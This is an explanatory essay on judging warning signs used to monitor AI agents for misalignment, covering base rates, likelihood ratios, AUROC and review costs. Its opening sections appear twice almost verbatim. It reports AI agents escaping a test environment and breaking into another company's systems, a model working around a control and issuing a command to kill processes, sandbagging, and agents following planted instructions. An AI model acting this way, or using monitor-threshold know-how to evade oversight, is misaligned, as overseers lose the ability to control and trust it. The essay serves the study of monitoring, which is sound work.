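# Common but uninformative warning signs in monitoring AI agents for misalignment

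## What makes a warning sign informative

In AI agent monitoring, a warning sign (or red flag) is a feature of an agent's record that someone treats as evidence of misalignment, such as a remark that the task might be a test or a command that the agent reworded after the system refused it. Many of these features appear in harmless runs almost as often as in harmful ones. A reviewer who searches for one of them may find it in nearly all of two hundred records. This could mean either that almost every run is suspect or that the feature is an ordinary part of how agents work, and finding it in another record does not help the reviewer decide which.

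In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) gave a language model the records of agents that handled airline and retail requests from simulated customers, and asked it whether each run had failed. The model called 99% of the runs failures. About nine in ten really had failed, so its verdicts were mostly right, but they were useless for telling a failed run from a good one. The model's confidence in each verdict also ranked the runs no better than chance. Failing at a task is not the same as misalignment, but a warning sign that appears in nearly every run is uninformative for the same reason.

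### Agents, transcripts and monitors

An AI agent is a language model set up to work by itself toward a goal. It calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results and chooses its next step. A transcript is the full record of one run, made up of the messages, the tool calls, their results and, where available, the model's written reasoning. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) lists things that reviewers search transcripts for, including the word "hack", repeated calls to a tool that keeps failing, a change of goal halfway through, and words like "test" or "scenario" that may mean the model has noticed it is being evaluated. All of these can have innocent causes; for example, an agent debugging a program will write "test" dozens of times.

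A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is an attractive place to look for warning signs because models that misbehave often write their plans there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples.

A monitor is a person, a simple program or another AI model that reads each transcript and scores how suspicious it is. If the score is high enough, the monitor flags the transcript for closer review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how frontier AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. AI monitors read the transcripts after the agents have acted, and people examine what the monitors flag. The worry is that a misaligned agent could use its access to, for example, sabotage research into the risks of AI.

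Misalignment is the hardest of these words to define. Roughly, an agent is misaligned in a run when it pursues something that its developers and users did not want. If it tries to do the job and gets it wrong, that is an honest failure instead. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the category is too vague to withstand testing by a red team (people whose job is to find weaknesses).

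Before anyone quotes an error rate for a warning sign, someone has to write down what counts as misaligned. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a language model to extract episodes of misalignment, defined broadly as clashes between the agent's conduct and what the developer wanted, from 20,574 real coding sessions. A second pass by a language model checked each claim against its evidence and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 episodes, or 53.9%. When the researchers read 100 of the extracted records themselves, they repeatedly found that the first model had faulted agents for violating the model's own idea of good conduct when the developer had shown no sign of minding.

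### Sign against truth

With a definition in hand, four counts are enough to judge a sign.

| | Misaligned | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | a | b |
| Sign absent | c | d |

Medical researchers judge diagnostic tests using the same four cells, as *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains, and most of the terms here come from medicine. Sensitivity is a/(a + c), the share of misaligned transcripts that show the sign. The false positive rate is b/(b + d), the share of benign transcripts that show it. (Doctors usually quote specificity, which is one minus this rate.) The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all transcripts that are misaligned, whether or not they show the sign. The positive predictive value is a/(a + b), the share of misaligned transcripts among those a reviewer pulls because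 of the sign. Machine learning researchers call this value precision, and they call sensitivity recall.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are misaligned, a base rate of 0.1%. Sign A is common, such as the agent trying again after a refusal. It appears in 90% of the misaligned transcripts and 80% of the benign ones. Sign B is more unusual, such as the agent deleting a log it had no reason to touch for its task. It appears in 40% of the misaligned transcripts and 0.5% of the benign ones. These numbers are all invented for illustration.

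| | Misaligned | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign A present | 90 | 79,920 | 80,010 |
| Sign A absent | 10 | 19,980 | 19,990 |
| Sign B present | 40 | about 500 | about 540 |
| Sign B absent | 60 | about 99,400 | about 99,460 |

A reviewer who pulls every transcript with sign A gets 80,010 transcripts, of which 90 are misaligned. That is a positive predictive value of 0.11%, compared with 0.10% for transcripts picked at random. About 540 transcripts have sign B, and 40 of them are misaligned, which is a positive predictive value of 7.4%. If the reviewer only has time for 540 transcripts, choosing those with sign B would include 40 misaligned runs, while a random sample of those with sign A would include 0.6 on average.

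Although 90% of misaligned runs show sign A, only 0.11% of runs that show sign A are misaligned. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and mistaking the first for the second overstates the probability that a run showing sign A is misaligned by a factor of about 800.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the table. Write M for "this transcript is misaligned" and S for "this transcript shows the sign". The rule is

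$$P(M \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(S)}$$

and there is a matching line for benign transcripts, with "not M" in place of M. Divide the first line by the second. The awkward term P(S), the overall frequency of the sign, cancels, and what remains is the form that *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* derives for a disease and a test result:

$$\frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(\text{not } M \mid S)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid \text{not } M)}$$

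The odds of misalignment after seeing the sign are the odds before, times the likelihood ratio. (Odds count misaligned cases per benign case, so odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 20%.)

In the example, the starting odds of misalignment are 1 to 999. Sign A has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, which moves the odds to about 1 to 888. Sign B has a ratio of 0.40/0.005 = 80, which moves the same starting odds to about 1 to 12.5, the 7.4% in the table. The odds form separates how common misalignment is from how much evidence the sign provides, which are easy to confuse.

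### The missing benign rate

Sign A appears in 90% of bad runs, but how informative it is also depends on how often it appears in benign runs. If it appears in 90% of benign runs, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the sign is worthless. If it appears in 9%, the ratio is 10, and if it appears in 0.9%, the ratio is 100. Reporting only that a sign was present in most of the bad cases therefore doesn't show whether it is informative.

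This omission is easy because, after an incident, everybody reads the transcript of that incident. Formal testing can have the same gap. According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic test whether their monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain harmful actions. This measures sensitivity. GovAI makes five recommendations about what companies should report and how realistic the attacks should be, but none covers the false positive rate. Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to compare any pattern they find against a baseline, for instance by comparing how often a model mentions being evaluated during evaluations with how often it does so in real use.

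Benign rates also rise as runs get longer, which partly explains why a reviewer of long transcripts nearly always finds something. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that if a check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a harmless run contains ten such checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With twenty checks it is 64%. By the same formula, about 31 checks are enough to reach sign A's 80%, and many agent runs have more than 31 steps. These figures assume that the checks are independent. If they are not, the figure for ten checks could be anywhere between 5% and 50%.

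### Strong signs and rare events

Unlike Sign A, Sign B is an excellent sign, but more than nine in ten of its flags are false. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* reproduces a rough guide from medicine in which a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 means a "minimal" increase in the likelihood of disease and one above 10 means an increase that is "large and often conclusive". The guide fits Sign A's ratio of 1.125 well enough, but it doesn't fit Sign B's ratio of 80, because a flag from Sign B is nowhere near conclusive.

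The guide works better in a clinic because patients who get a diagnostic test usually have symptoms already, so the odds start much higher than they do in monitoring. If 30% of transcripts were misaligned, a flag from sign B would be right 97% of the time. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a sign needs a likelihood ratio of 999 for half its flags to be right. A sign that catches 40% of misaligned transcripts would need a false positive rate of 0.04%, or about 40 of 99,900 benign transcripts.

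Reviewers also can't rely on intuition to estimate the likelihood ratio. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* calculated the ratios implied by the probabilities that medical practitioners gave before and after a test result. For a positive exercise stress test as a sign of cardiac ischemia (too little blood reaching the heart), the median was 21, while the evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7. For urine cultures as a test for urinary tract infection, the practitioners' ratio was exactly right, at 9.0. Because the error varies so much between familiar tests, I see no single correction that would be safe to apply to intuitive estimates, and people who read agent transcripts have had far less practice than doctors.

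## What makes a warning sign informative

In AI agent monitoring, a warning sign (or red flag) is a feature of an agent's record that someone treats as evidence of misalignment, such as a remark that the task might be a test or a command that the agent reworded after the system refused it. Many of these features appear in harmless runs almost as often as in harmful ones. If a reviewer finds one of them in nearly all of two hundred records, either almost every run is suspect or the feature is an ordinary part of how agents work, and finding it in another record does not help to decide which.

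In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) gave a language model the records of agents that handled airline and retail requests from simulated customers, and asked it whether each run had failed. The model called 99% of them failures. About nine in ten of the runs had failed, so the verdicts were mostly right, but they were useless for telling a failed run from a good one. The model's confidence in each verdict also ranked the runs no better than chance. Failing at a task is not the same as misalignment, but a misalignment monitor that flags nearly every run would be uninformative for the same reason.

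### Agents, transcripts and monitors

An AI agent is a language model set up to work toward a goal by itself. It calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results and picks the next step. A run's transcript is the full record of its messages, tool calls, tool results and, where available, the model's written reasoning. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists things that reviewers search transcripts for, including the word "hack", repeated calls to a tool that keeps failing, a change of goal halfway through, and words like "test" or "scenario" that may mean the model has noticed it is being evaluated. All of these can easily have innocent causes. For example, an agent debugging a program will write "test" dozens of times.

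A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is an attractive place to look for warning signs because models that misbehave often write their plans there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples.

A monitor is a person, a simple program or an AI model that reads an agent's transcripts and scores how suspicious they are. If a transcript scores high enough, the monitor flags it for closer review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how frontier AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. AI monitors read the transcripts after the fact, and people examine the ones that are flagged. The worry is that a misaligned agent could use its access to, for example, sabotage research into the risks of AI.

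Misalignment is the hardest of these words to define. Roughly, an agent is misaligned in a run when it pursues something that its developers and users did not want. If it tries to do the job and gets it wrong, that is an honest failure. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the category is too fuzzy to withstand a red team (people whose job is to find flaws).

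The definition of misalignment also matters in practice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a language model to extract episodes of misalignment from 20,574 real coding sessions, defining misalignment broadly as a clash between the agent's conduct and what the developer wanted. A second language model pass checked each claim against its evidence and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 episodes (53.9%). When the researchers read 100 of the extracted records themselves, they found that the first model had repeatedly faulted agents for violating its own standards of good conduct when the developer had shown no sign of minding. Anyone quoting an error rate for a warning sign therefore first needs a written definition of what counts as misaligned.

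### Sign against truth

With a definition in hand, four counts are enough to judge a sign.

| | Misaligned | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | a | b |
| Sign absent | c | d |

Medical researchers judge diagnostic tests from the same four cells, as *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* sets out, and most of the vocabulary comes from medicine. Sensitivity is a/(a + c), the share of misaligned transcripts that show the sign. The false positive rate is b/(b + d), the share of benign transcripts that show it. Doctors usually quote specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all transcripts that are misaligned, and it does not depend on the sign. The positive predictive value is a/(a + b), the share of transcripts pulled for review because of the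 sign that are misaligned. Machine learning researchers call this precision, and they call sensitivity recall.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts are misaligned, a base rate of 0.1%. Sign A is a common behavior, such as the agent trying again after a refusal. It appears in 90% of the misaligned transcripts and 80% of the benign ones. Sign B is more unusual, such as the agent deleting a log that the task gave it no reason to touch. It appears in 40% of the misaligned transcripts and 0.5% of the benign ones.

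| | Misaligned | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign A present | 90 | 79,920 | 80,010 |
| Sign A absent | 10 | 19,980 | 19,990 |
| Sign B present | 40 | about 500 | about 540 |
| Sign B absent | 60 | about 99,400 | about 99,460 |

A reviewer who pulls every transcript with sign A gets 80,010 of them, of which 90 are misaligned. That is a positive predictive value of 0.11%, compared with 0.10% for transcripts picked at random. Sign B appears in about 540 transcripts, of which 40, or 7.4%, are misaligned. If the reviewer only has time for 540 transcripts, a random 540 with sign A would contain 0.6 misaligned runs on average, compared with 40 in those with sign B.

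Sign A appears in 90% of misaligned runs, but only 0.11% of the runs that show sign A are misaligned. These two shares are easy to confuse because they sound nearly the same when described in words.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the table. Write M for "this transcript is misaligned" and S for "this transcript shows the sign". The rule is

$$P(M \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(S)}$$

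and there is a matching line for benign transcripts, with "not M" in place of M. Divide the line for misaligned transcripts by the line for benign ones. The awkward term P(S), the overall frequency of the sign, cancels, and what remains is the form that *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* derives for a disease and a test result:

$$\frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(\text{not } M \mid S)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid \text{not } M)}$$

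The odds of misalignment after seeing the sign are the odds before, times the likelihood ratio. (Odds count misaligned cases per benign case, so odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 20%.)

In the example, the starting odds of misalignment are 1 to 999. Sign A has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, which changes the odds to 1 to 888. Sign B has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.005 = 80, which changes them to about 1 to 12.5, the 7.4% in the table. The odds form is useful because it separates how common misalignment is from how much the sign bears on it, which are easy to confuse.

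### The missing benign rate

Sign A appears in 90% of bad runs, but its value as evidence depends on how often it also appears in benign runs. If it appears in 90% of benign runs, the ratio is 1 and the sign is worthless. If it appears in 9%, the ratio is 10, and if it appears in 0.9%, the ratio is 100. Anyone who reports only that a sign was present in most of the bad cases has left out the benign rate, which readers need to judge whether the sign is informative.

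It is easy to forget to check how often a warning sign appears in ordinary transcripts, since after an incident everybody reads the transcript of the incident. Formal testing can have the same gap. According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic measure their monitors' sensitivity by checking whether they flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain harmful actions. GovAI's five recommendations cover what companies should report and how realistic the attacks should be, but they don't include reporting the false positive rate. Dubois and colleagues do advise analysts to compare any pattern they find against a baseline, for instance by checking how often a model mentions evaluation in real use as well as in tests.

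Benign rates also rise as runs get longer, which partly explains why reviewers of long transcripts nearly always find something. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates this effect. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a harmless run contains ten checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With twenty checks it is 64%. About 31 checks are enough to reach sign A's 80%, and many agent runs have more than 31 steps. These figures assume that the checks are independent. If they are not, the figure for ten checks could be anywhere between 5% and 50%.

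### Strong signs and rare events

Sign B is an excellent sign, but more than nine in ten of its flags are false. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* reproduces a rough guide from medicine in which a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 means a "minimal" increase in the likelihood of disease and a ratio above 10 means a "large and often conclusive" one. Sign A's ratio of 1.125 fits the guide well enough. Sign B's ratio is eight times the guide's top threshold, yet its flags are far from conclusive.

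The guide works better in a clinic because patients who get a diagnostic test usually have symptoms already, so the odds of disease start much higher. If 30% of transcripts were misaligned, a flag from sign B would be right 97% of the time. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a sign needs a likelihood ratio of 999 for its flags to be right half the time. A sign that catches 40% of misaligned runs would therefore need a false positive rate of 0.04%, or about 40 false flags in 99,900 benign transcripts.

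Reviewers also can't rely on intuition to estimate a sign's likelihood ratio. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* calculated the likelihood ratios implied by the probabilities that medical practitioners gave before and after a test result. For a positive exercise stress test as a sign of cardiac ischemia (too little blood reaching the heart), the median was 21, while the evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7. For a positive urine culture as a sign of urinary tract infection, the same practitioners were exactly right, at 9.0. Because the errors are so uneven, reviewers can't correct their intuition with a standard discount and need to find the ratio by counting cases.

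How much more often a warning sign appears in bad runs than in harmless ones (its likelihood ratio) depends on which runs were counted. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* makes this point about medical tests, whose likelihood ratios vary with the setting, earlier tests, and the patient's age and sex. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) shows how large the effect can be for agents. It studies programs that try to detect when an agent has followed instructions planted by an attacker. One detector flagged 77% of hijacked runs, 11.8% of ordinary benign runs, and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 6.5 against ordinary runs and about 2 against hard negatives. "Tested on benign transcripts" could describe either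 comparison, although a flag from this detector is much weaker evidence of hijacking in the second.

### When the sign is missing

A missing sign is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio equal to the share of misaligned runs without the sign divided by the share of benign runs without it. For sign A that is 10% over 20%, or 0.5, so not finding sign A in a transcript halves the odds of misalignment, while finding it raises them by an eighth. When a sign is very common, nearly all of its information comes from the few transcripts that lack it.

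For sign B, the same calculation gives 60% divided by 99.5%, or about 0.6. The absence of sign A, which is almost worthless when present, is therefore a slightly better reason to set a transcript aside than the absence of sign B, which is excellent when present. It is less clear whether this is worth acting on, since a reviewer who skips the 19,990 transcripts without sign A saves a fifth of the reading but misses 10 of the 100 misaligned runs.

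### ROC curves and AUROC

A sign is either present or absent, but most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the monitor flags a transcript. A lower threshold flags more misaligned runs and more benign ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen misaligned run scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

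AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors. But it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and a reviewer who can read about 500 of the 100,000 transcripts only uses the first 0.5% of that range. A monitor that scores 7.8% of benign runs above every misaligned run, and all other benign runs below every misaligned run, has an AUROC of 0.922, which looks good. Yet it catches no misaligned runs at any false positive rate under 7.8%.

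Gao found a similar problem. A monitor that used a model's internal activations to predict whether an agent would carry out an attacker's planted instructions had an AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%. The 38 cases fell short of the 40 Gao had set in advance as the minimum for a proper test, and the threshold applied to sets of ten attempts at a task, while the AUROC applied to single attempts. But the same pattern can occur outside agent monitoring. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, warns that detectors can have a respectable AUROC with almost no sensitivity at low false positive rates, so its headline measure is sensitivity at a false positive rate of 1%.

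The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, it had a false positive rate of 19% on their full mix of benign runs. If 2% of runs are attacks, its positive predictive value is 7.6%, or twelve false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the base rate of the worked example, it is 0.4%. Sign B alone, treated as a monitor with only two possible scores, would rank well below this detector with an AUROC of 0.70, yet at that base rate its flags are correct about eighteen times as often. A stricter threshold for the detector would narrow the gap. Published evaluations seldom show this effect of the base rate. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the eleven varied that share.

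### Three views on common signs

People can accept all of this arithmetic and still disagree about what to do with a sign like A.

Reviewing every flagged transcript can be justified even when a sign's positive predictive value is tiny, if missing a case is sufficiently worse than wasting a review. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of documentation for developers, states that a flag means the agent's actions need review, not that the agent went against its instructions. Korbak and colleagues make a related point, that a high false positive rate is tolerable when responding to a flag takes little time or effort. But review can take a lot of time. At five minutes a transcript, reading everything sign A flags would take more than three years of full-time work, compared with about a week for sign B.

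Others would act on a sign, however sinister it looks, only after someone has counted how often it appears in harmless runs. Doctors eventually tested the red flags for serious disease in patients with back pain against benign cases in the same way. This rule would keep sign B and drop sign A.

Or one could count common signs instead of investigating them one at a time. If sign A went from 80% of transcripts to 95% in the week after a model update, something would have changed, even though sign A alone is not a good reason to read any single transcript. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* takes a similar approach, with a written rubric for each kind of misbehaviour and particular care to avoid false positives in the severe cases.

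Much of the disagreement is about facts. One is how large the likelihood ratios are for the signs reviewers use. If most of these signs resemble sign A, reviewing everything is unworkable on a limited budget, but if a good number resemble sign B, there is less to argue about. Another is whether hundreds of false alarms make a reviewer slower or more careless with the real one. If they do, the harm from each extra flag goes beyond the five minutes it takes to read. It also matters whether error rates measured on labelled examples still hold when a monitor runs on real transcripts, because testing signs against benign cases is much less useful if they don't. The last is whether anyone can tell if a count rose because the agents changed or because people gave them different tasks.

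## The case for reviewing every suspicious transcript

Someone who knows that only 0.11% of the transcripts with a certain sign are misaligned might still want to read all of them, because reviewing a harmless transcript takes a few minutes, while missing a misaligned one might cost millions of dollars or worse.

*ScopeJudge* (2026) studies AI models that check a hacking agent's actions before they run. These agents attack systems to test their security and are supposed to stay within an agreed scope. The paper explicitly treats missing a violation as worse than raising a false alarm. When the monitor misses a violation, the agent carries it out, whereas a false alarm means a person has to review a legitimate action, although enough false alarms could tire that person out. The study still doesn't recommend flagging everything, and even its most cautious setting maximizes the violations caught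 only up to the point where precision collapses.

A recent incident gives some idea of how disruptive and expensive a serious case can be. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, partly because of the breach and partly because an unreleased model had produced strong results in internal tests. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis alone, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* At $50 each, that would pay for 8,000 ordinary reviews,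 though it is unclear whether any of them would have stopped the breach.

### What a flag means

OpenAI's developer documentation describes a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. A flag is a request for review, not a finding against the user or the agent, and OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss real problems and flag legitimate work. According to OpenAI's user help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a pause means that the agent's actions are worth reviewing, not necessarily that the agent made a mistake.

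The high rate of false flags is a weak objection to reviewing every flagged transcript. If 999 out of 1,000 flagged agents did nothing wrong, it would be wrong to treat each flag as a verdict, but it could still be sensible to take a quick look, just as a doctor can order a scan without concluding that the patient has cancer.

However, a flag can interrupt the agent's work as well as take time to review. Developers who use the models through OpenAI's API (its interface for other programs) generally can't resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped, so they may lose the rest of the run to a false flag. People who use the company's own apps can often let the agent continue after checking its work.

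OpenAI's monitoring is also narrower than a review of every suspicious transcript. It checks whether agents follow instructions properly in consequential situations, such as when they transfer sensitive data or make destructive changes. This selects runs partly by how much damage the agent could do, and acting on a weak sign is easier to justify when the damage could be large.

### If the first serious case shows only weak signs

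Nobody can measure how often a sign appears in a kind of misconduct that has never happened. A developer who acts only on signs with a proven record could therefore miss the first serious case of a new kind.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) partly supports this worry. It describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. In one case, each step could look acceptable on its own while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. But the model also wrote openly in its reasoning that it was working around a control, so anyone reading the full transcript would also have found a strong warning sign. The case is therefore better evidence for reading whole transcripts than for investigating weak signs.

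OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run. It made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative, then tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The case for reviewing every suspicious transcript is probably strongest when developers do it at first and narrow the review later, because they learn from the early reviews which warning signs are worth keeping.

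Weak signs can also help people decide where to look. In a January 2026 post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reported that conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Users did not seem to notice some of the violations. If violations are rare, this sign has a likelihood ratio of at most about 2, which is weak but better than sign A's 1.125.

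However, if the first serious case looks almost ordinary, reviewers would be nearly as likely to find it by picking transcripts at random as by looking for sign A. A random sample would also include misaligned runs that show none of the known signs. The argument from weak signs is therefore a reason to read widely, but it gives little reason to focus on transcripts with sign A.

### When a review is worth its cost

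The argument from costs can be made exact. Write p for the probability that a transcript is misaligned, r for the chance that a reviewer recognises the misalignment if it is there, L for the loss that the review would then avert, and C for the cost of the review. On average, a review averts a loss of p × r × L, so it is worth doing when

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

or, dividing both sides by r × L,

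$$p > \frac{C}{r \times L}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold. It falls when reviews get cheaper, when reviewers get better and when the stakes rise.

L includes only the loss that a review can still prevent. OpenAI's monitor works alongside the agent without approving each action in advance, so an action may already be complete when the flag arrives, and stopping the agent does not undo it. But L can be larger than the damage from a single run if finding one case lets the developer fix the cause before the problem recurs.

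Suppose a review costs $50, catching a misaligned run averts a loss of $1 million, and reviewers recognise half of the misaligned runs they read. A review is then worth its cost if the probability that the run is misaligned exceeds 50/(0.5 × 1,000,000), or 0.01%. In the example with signs A and B, the base rate is 0.1%, ten times that threshold, so reviewing a random transcript costs $50 and averts an average of $500 in losses.

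| Transcript | Probability of misalignment | Average loss averted by one $50 review |
|---|---|---|
| Sign A present | 0.11% | about $560 |
| Sign A absent | 0.05% | about $250 |
| Sign B present | 7.4% | about $37,000 |
| Sign B absent | 0.06% | about $300 |
| Picked at random | 0.10% | $500 |

In every row, reading a transcript is worth more than the $50 it costs. Reading all 100,000 transcripts would cost $5 million and avert $50 million of losses on average. Under these assumptions, the right policy is to read every transcript, including those with no warning sign.

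This result is awkward for anyone who wanted to review the transcripts with sign A because they have sign A. Neither sign A nor sign B changed a single decision, even though sign B is an excellent sign. The high stakes and how little effort a review takes determined every decision.

A sign affects the decision only if the threshold lies between the probability of misalignment without the sign and the probability with it. For sign A, those probabilities are 0.05% and 0.11%, so if the other figures stay the same, the loss averted would have to be between about $89,000 and $200,000. With a smaller loss, even the transcripts with sign A aren't worth reading, and with a larger one, the transcripts without it are worth reading too. Sign B is more informative than the common sign A, so it affects the decision over a much wider range of estimated losses, from about $1,350 to about $166,000.

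### Which cases cost a million dollars?

The conclusion that everything is worth reading depends heavily on the $1 million figure, which has to be the average for all runs that count as misaligned, and many of those may do very little damage. When OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which its long-running model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out.

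Suppose that only one misaligned run in a thousand causes a $1 million loss that a review could prevent, and the rest do no harm. The average loss per misaligned run is then $1,000, and the probability of misalignment needed to justify a review rises to 10%. The probability for a random transcript is 100 times lower than that. Even a transcript with sign B, at 7.4%, does not justify a $50 review.

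The base rate and the loss therefore have to come from the same definition of misalignment. A broad definition that includes every time a coding agent annoyed a developer gives a high base rate and a low average loss, while a narrow one that includes only serious sabotage gives the reverse. Anyone who combines the broad definition's base rate with the narrow definition's loss will nearly always conclude that every transcript is worth reading.

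### When there isn't time to read everything

The rule also assumes that another $50 can always buy another review. If $50 pays for half an hour of a skilled reviewer's time, 100,000 transcripts would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working full-time for a year. Some companies could hire that many, but the number of transcripts grows with the use of agents, and reviewers who understand the work well enough to recognise misalignment may be hard to find.

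Suppose the team only has time for 540 reviews. Each review then costs $50 and also means giving up whatever the team would have found in another transcript. Reviewing a transcript with sign A is worth $560, well above the $50 it costs, but it is a bad choice if it takes the place of a transcript with sign B, which is worth about $37,000 to review.

Every transcript is still worth reading, but that no longer helps the team decide which ones to read first. Sign A is only a weak reason to read a transcript sooner.

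### Could AI do the reading?

Defenders of reviewing every suspicious transcript can reply that limited human time matters less if AI models do most of the reading. Something like this already happens in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which normally works inside a sandbox (a restricted environment) and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an AI reviewer that gives this approval in place of the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval, and each would previously have interrupted a user. The AI reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

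AI review cut interruptions from 720 to three, a very large reduction. But the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have stopped, so we can't use it to judge how much AI review catches.

Companies can also combine AI and human reviewers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's system for its own agents. The system starts with probes that read a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and finally a human response.

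Using AI to review every suspicious transcript is practical only if the reviews are cheap. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which in August 2026 was the company's riskiest work. If an agent's run costs $10 in computing, monitoring adds $2, far less than $50. Closer reading can cost much more. METR's $400,000 covered about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each, though that paid for a whole investigation, including some extremely long transcripts, rather than a single reading of each. At $300 each, 100,000 transcripts would cost $30 million.

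The AI reviewers also have to clear enough harmless transcripts that people can read the rest. In Hall and Thompson's tests, the strongest AI auditors caught about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do, at a false positive rate of 5%. An AI reviewer that did equally well in the running example would pass 80 misaligned transcripts and about 5,000 benign ones to people. That is about a twentieth of the original pile, but more than nine times as many as a team with time for 540 reviews can read. To get down to 540 without missing more misaligned transcripts, the AI reviewer would need a false positive rate below about 0.5%.

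The AI reviewer also misses 20 misaligned runs. If people recognise half of the misaligned runs that reach them, they now find 40 instead of 50. At $1 million each, the ten lost cases cost $10 million, while the AI reviewer saves less than $5 million of human reviewing time. Under the same assumptions that made it worthwhile to read everything, a company that can afford to have people do so still should, and the AI reviewer is an improvement only if the company can't afford it. Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested did not seem feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case. Unfortunately, the argument for flagging transcripts broadly is strongest in those situations.

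## The case for acting only on signs tested against benign cases

People usually learn which warning signs to look for by reading transcripts of runs that went badly. If an agent that sabotaged a project had earlier remarked that the task looked like a test, that remark goes on the list. The stricter view is that the remark is only a hypothesized warning sign until someone has counted how often it also appears in runs where nothing went wrong, and that until then nobody should stop an agent or use scarce reviewing time because of it.

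### Meehl and Rosen on signs and base rates

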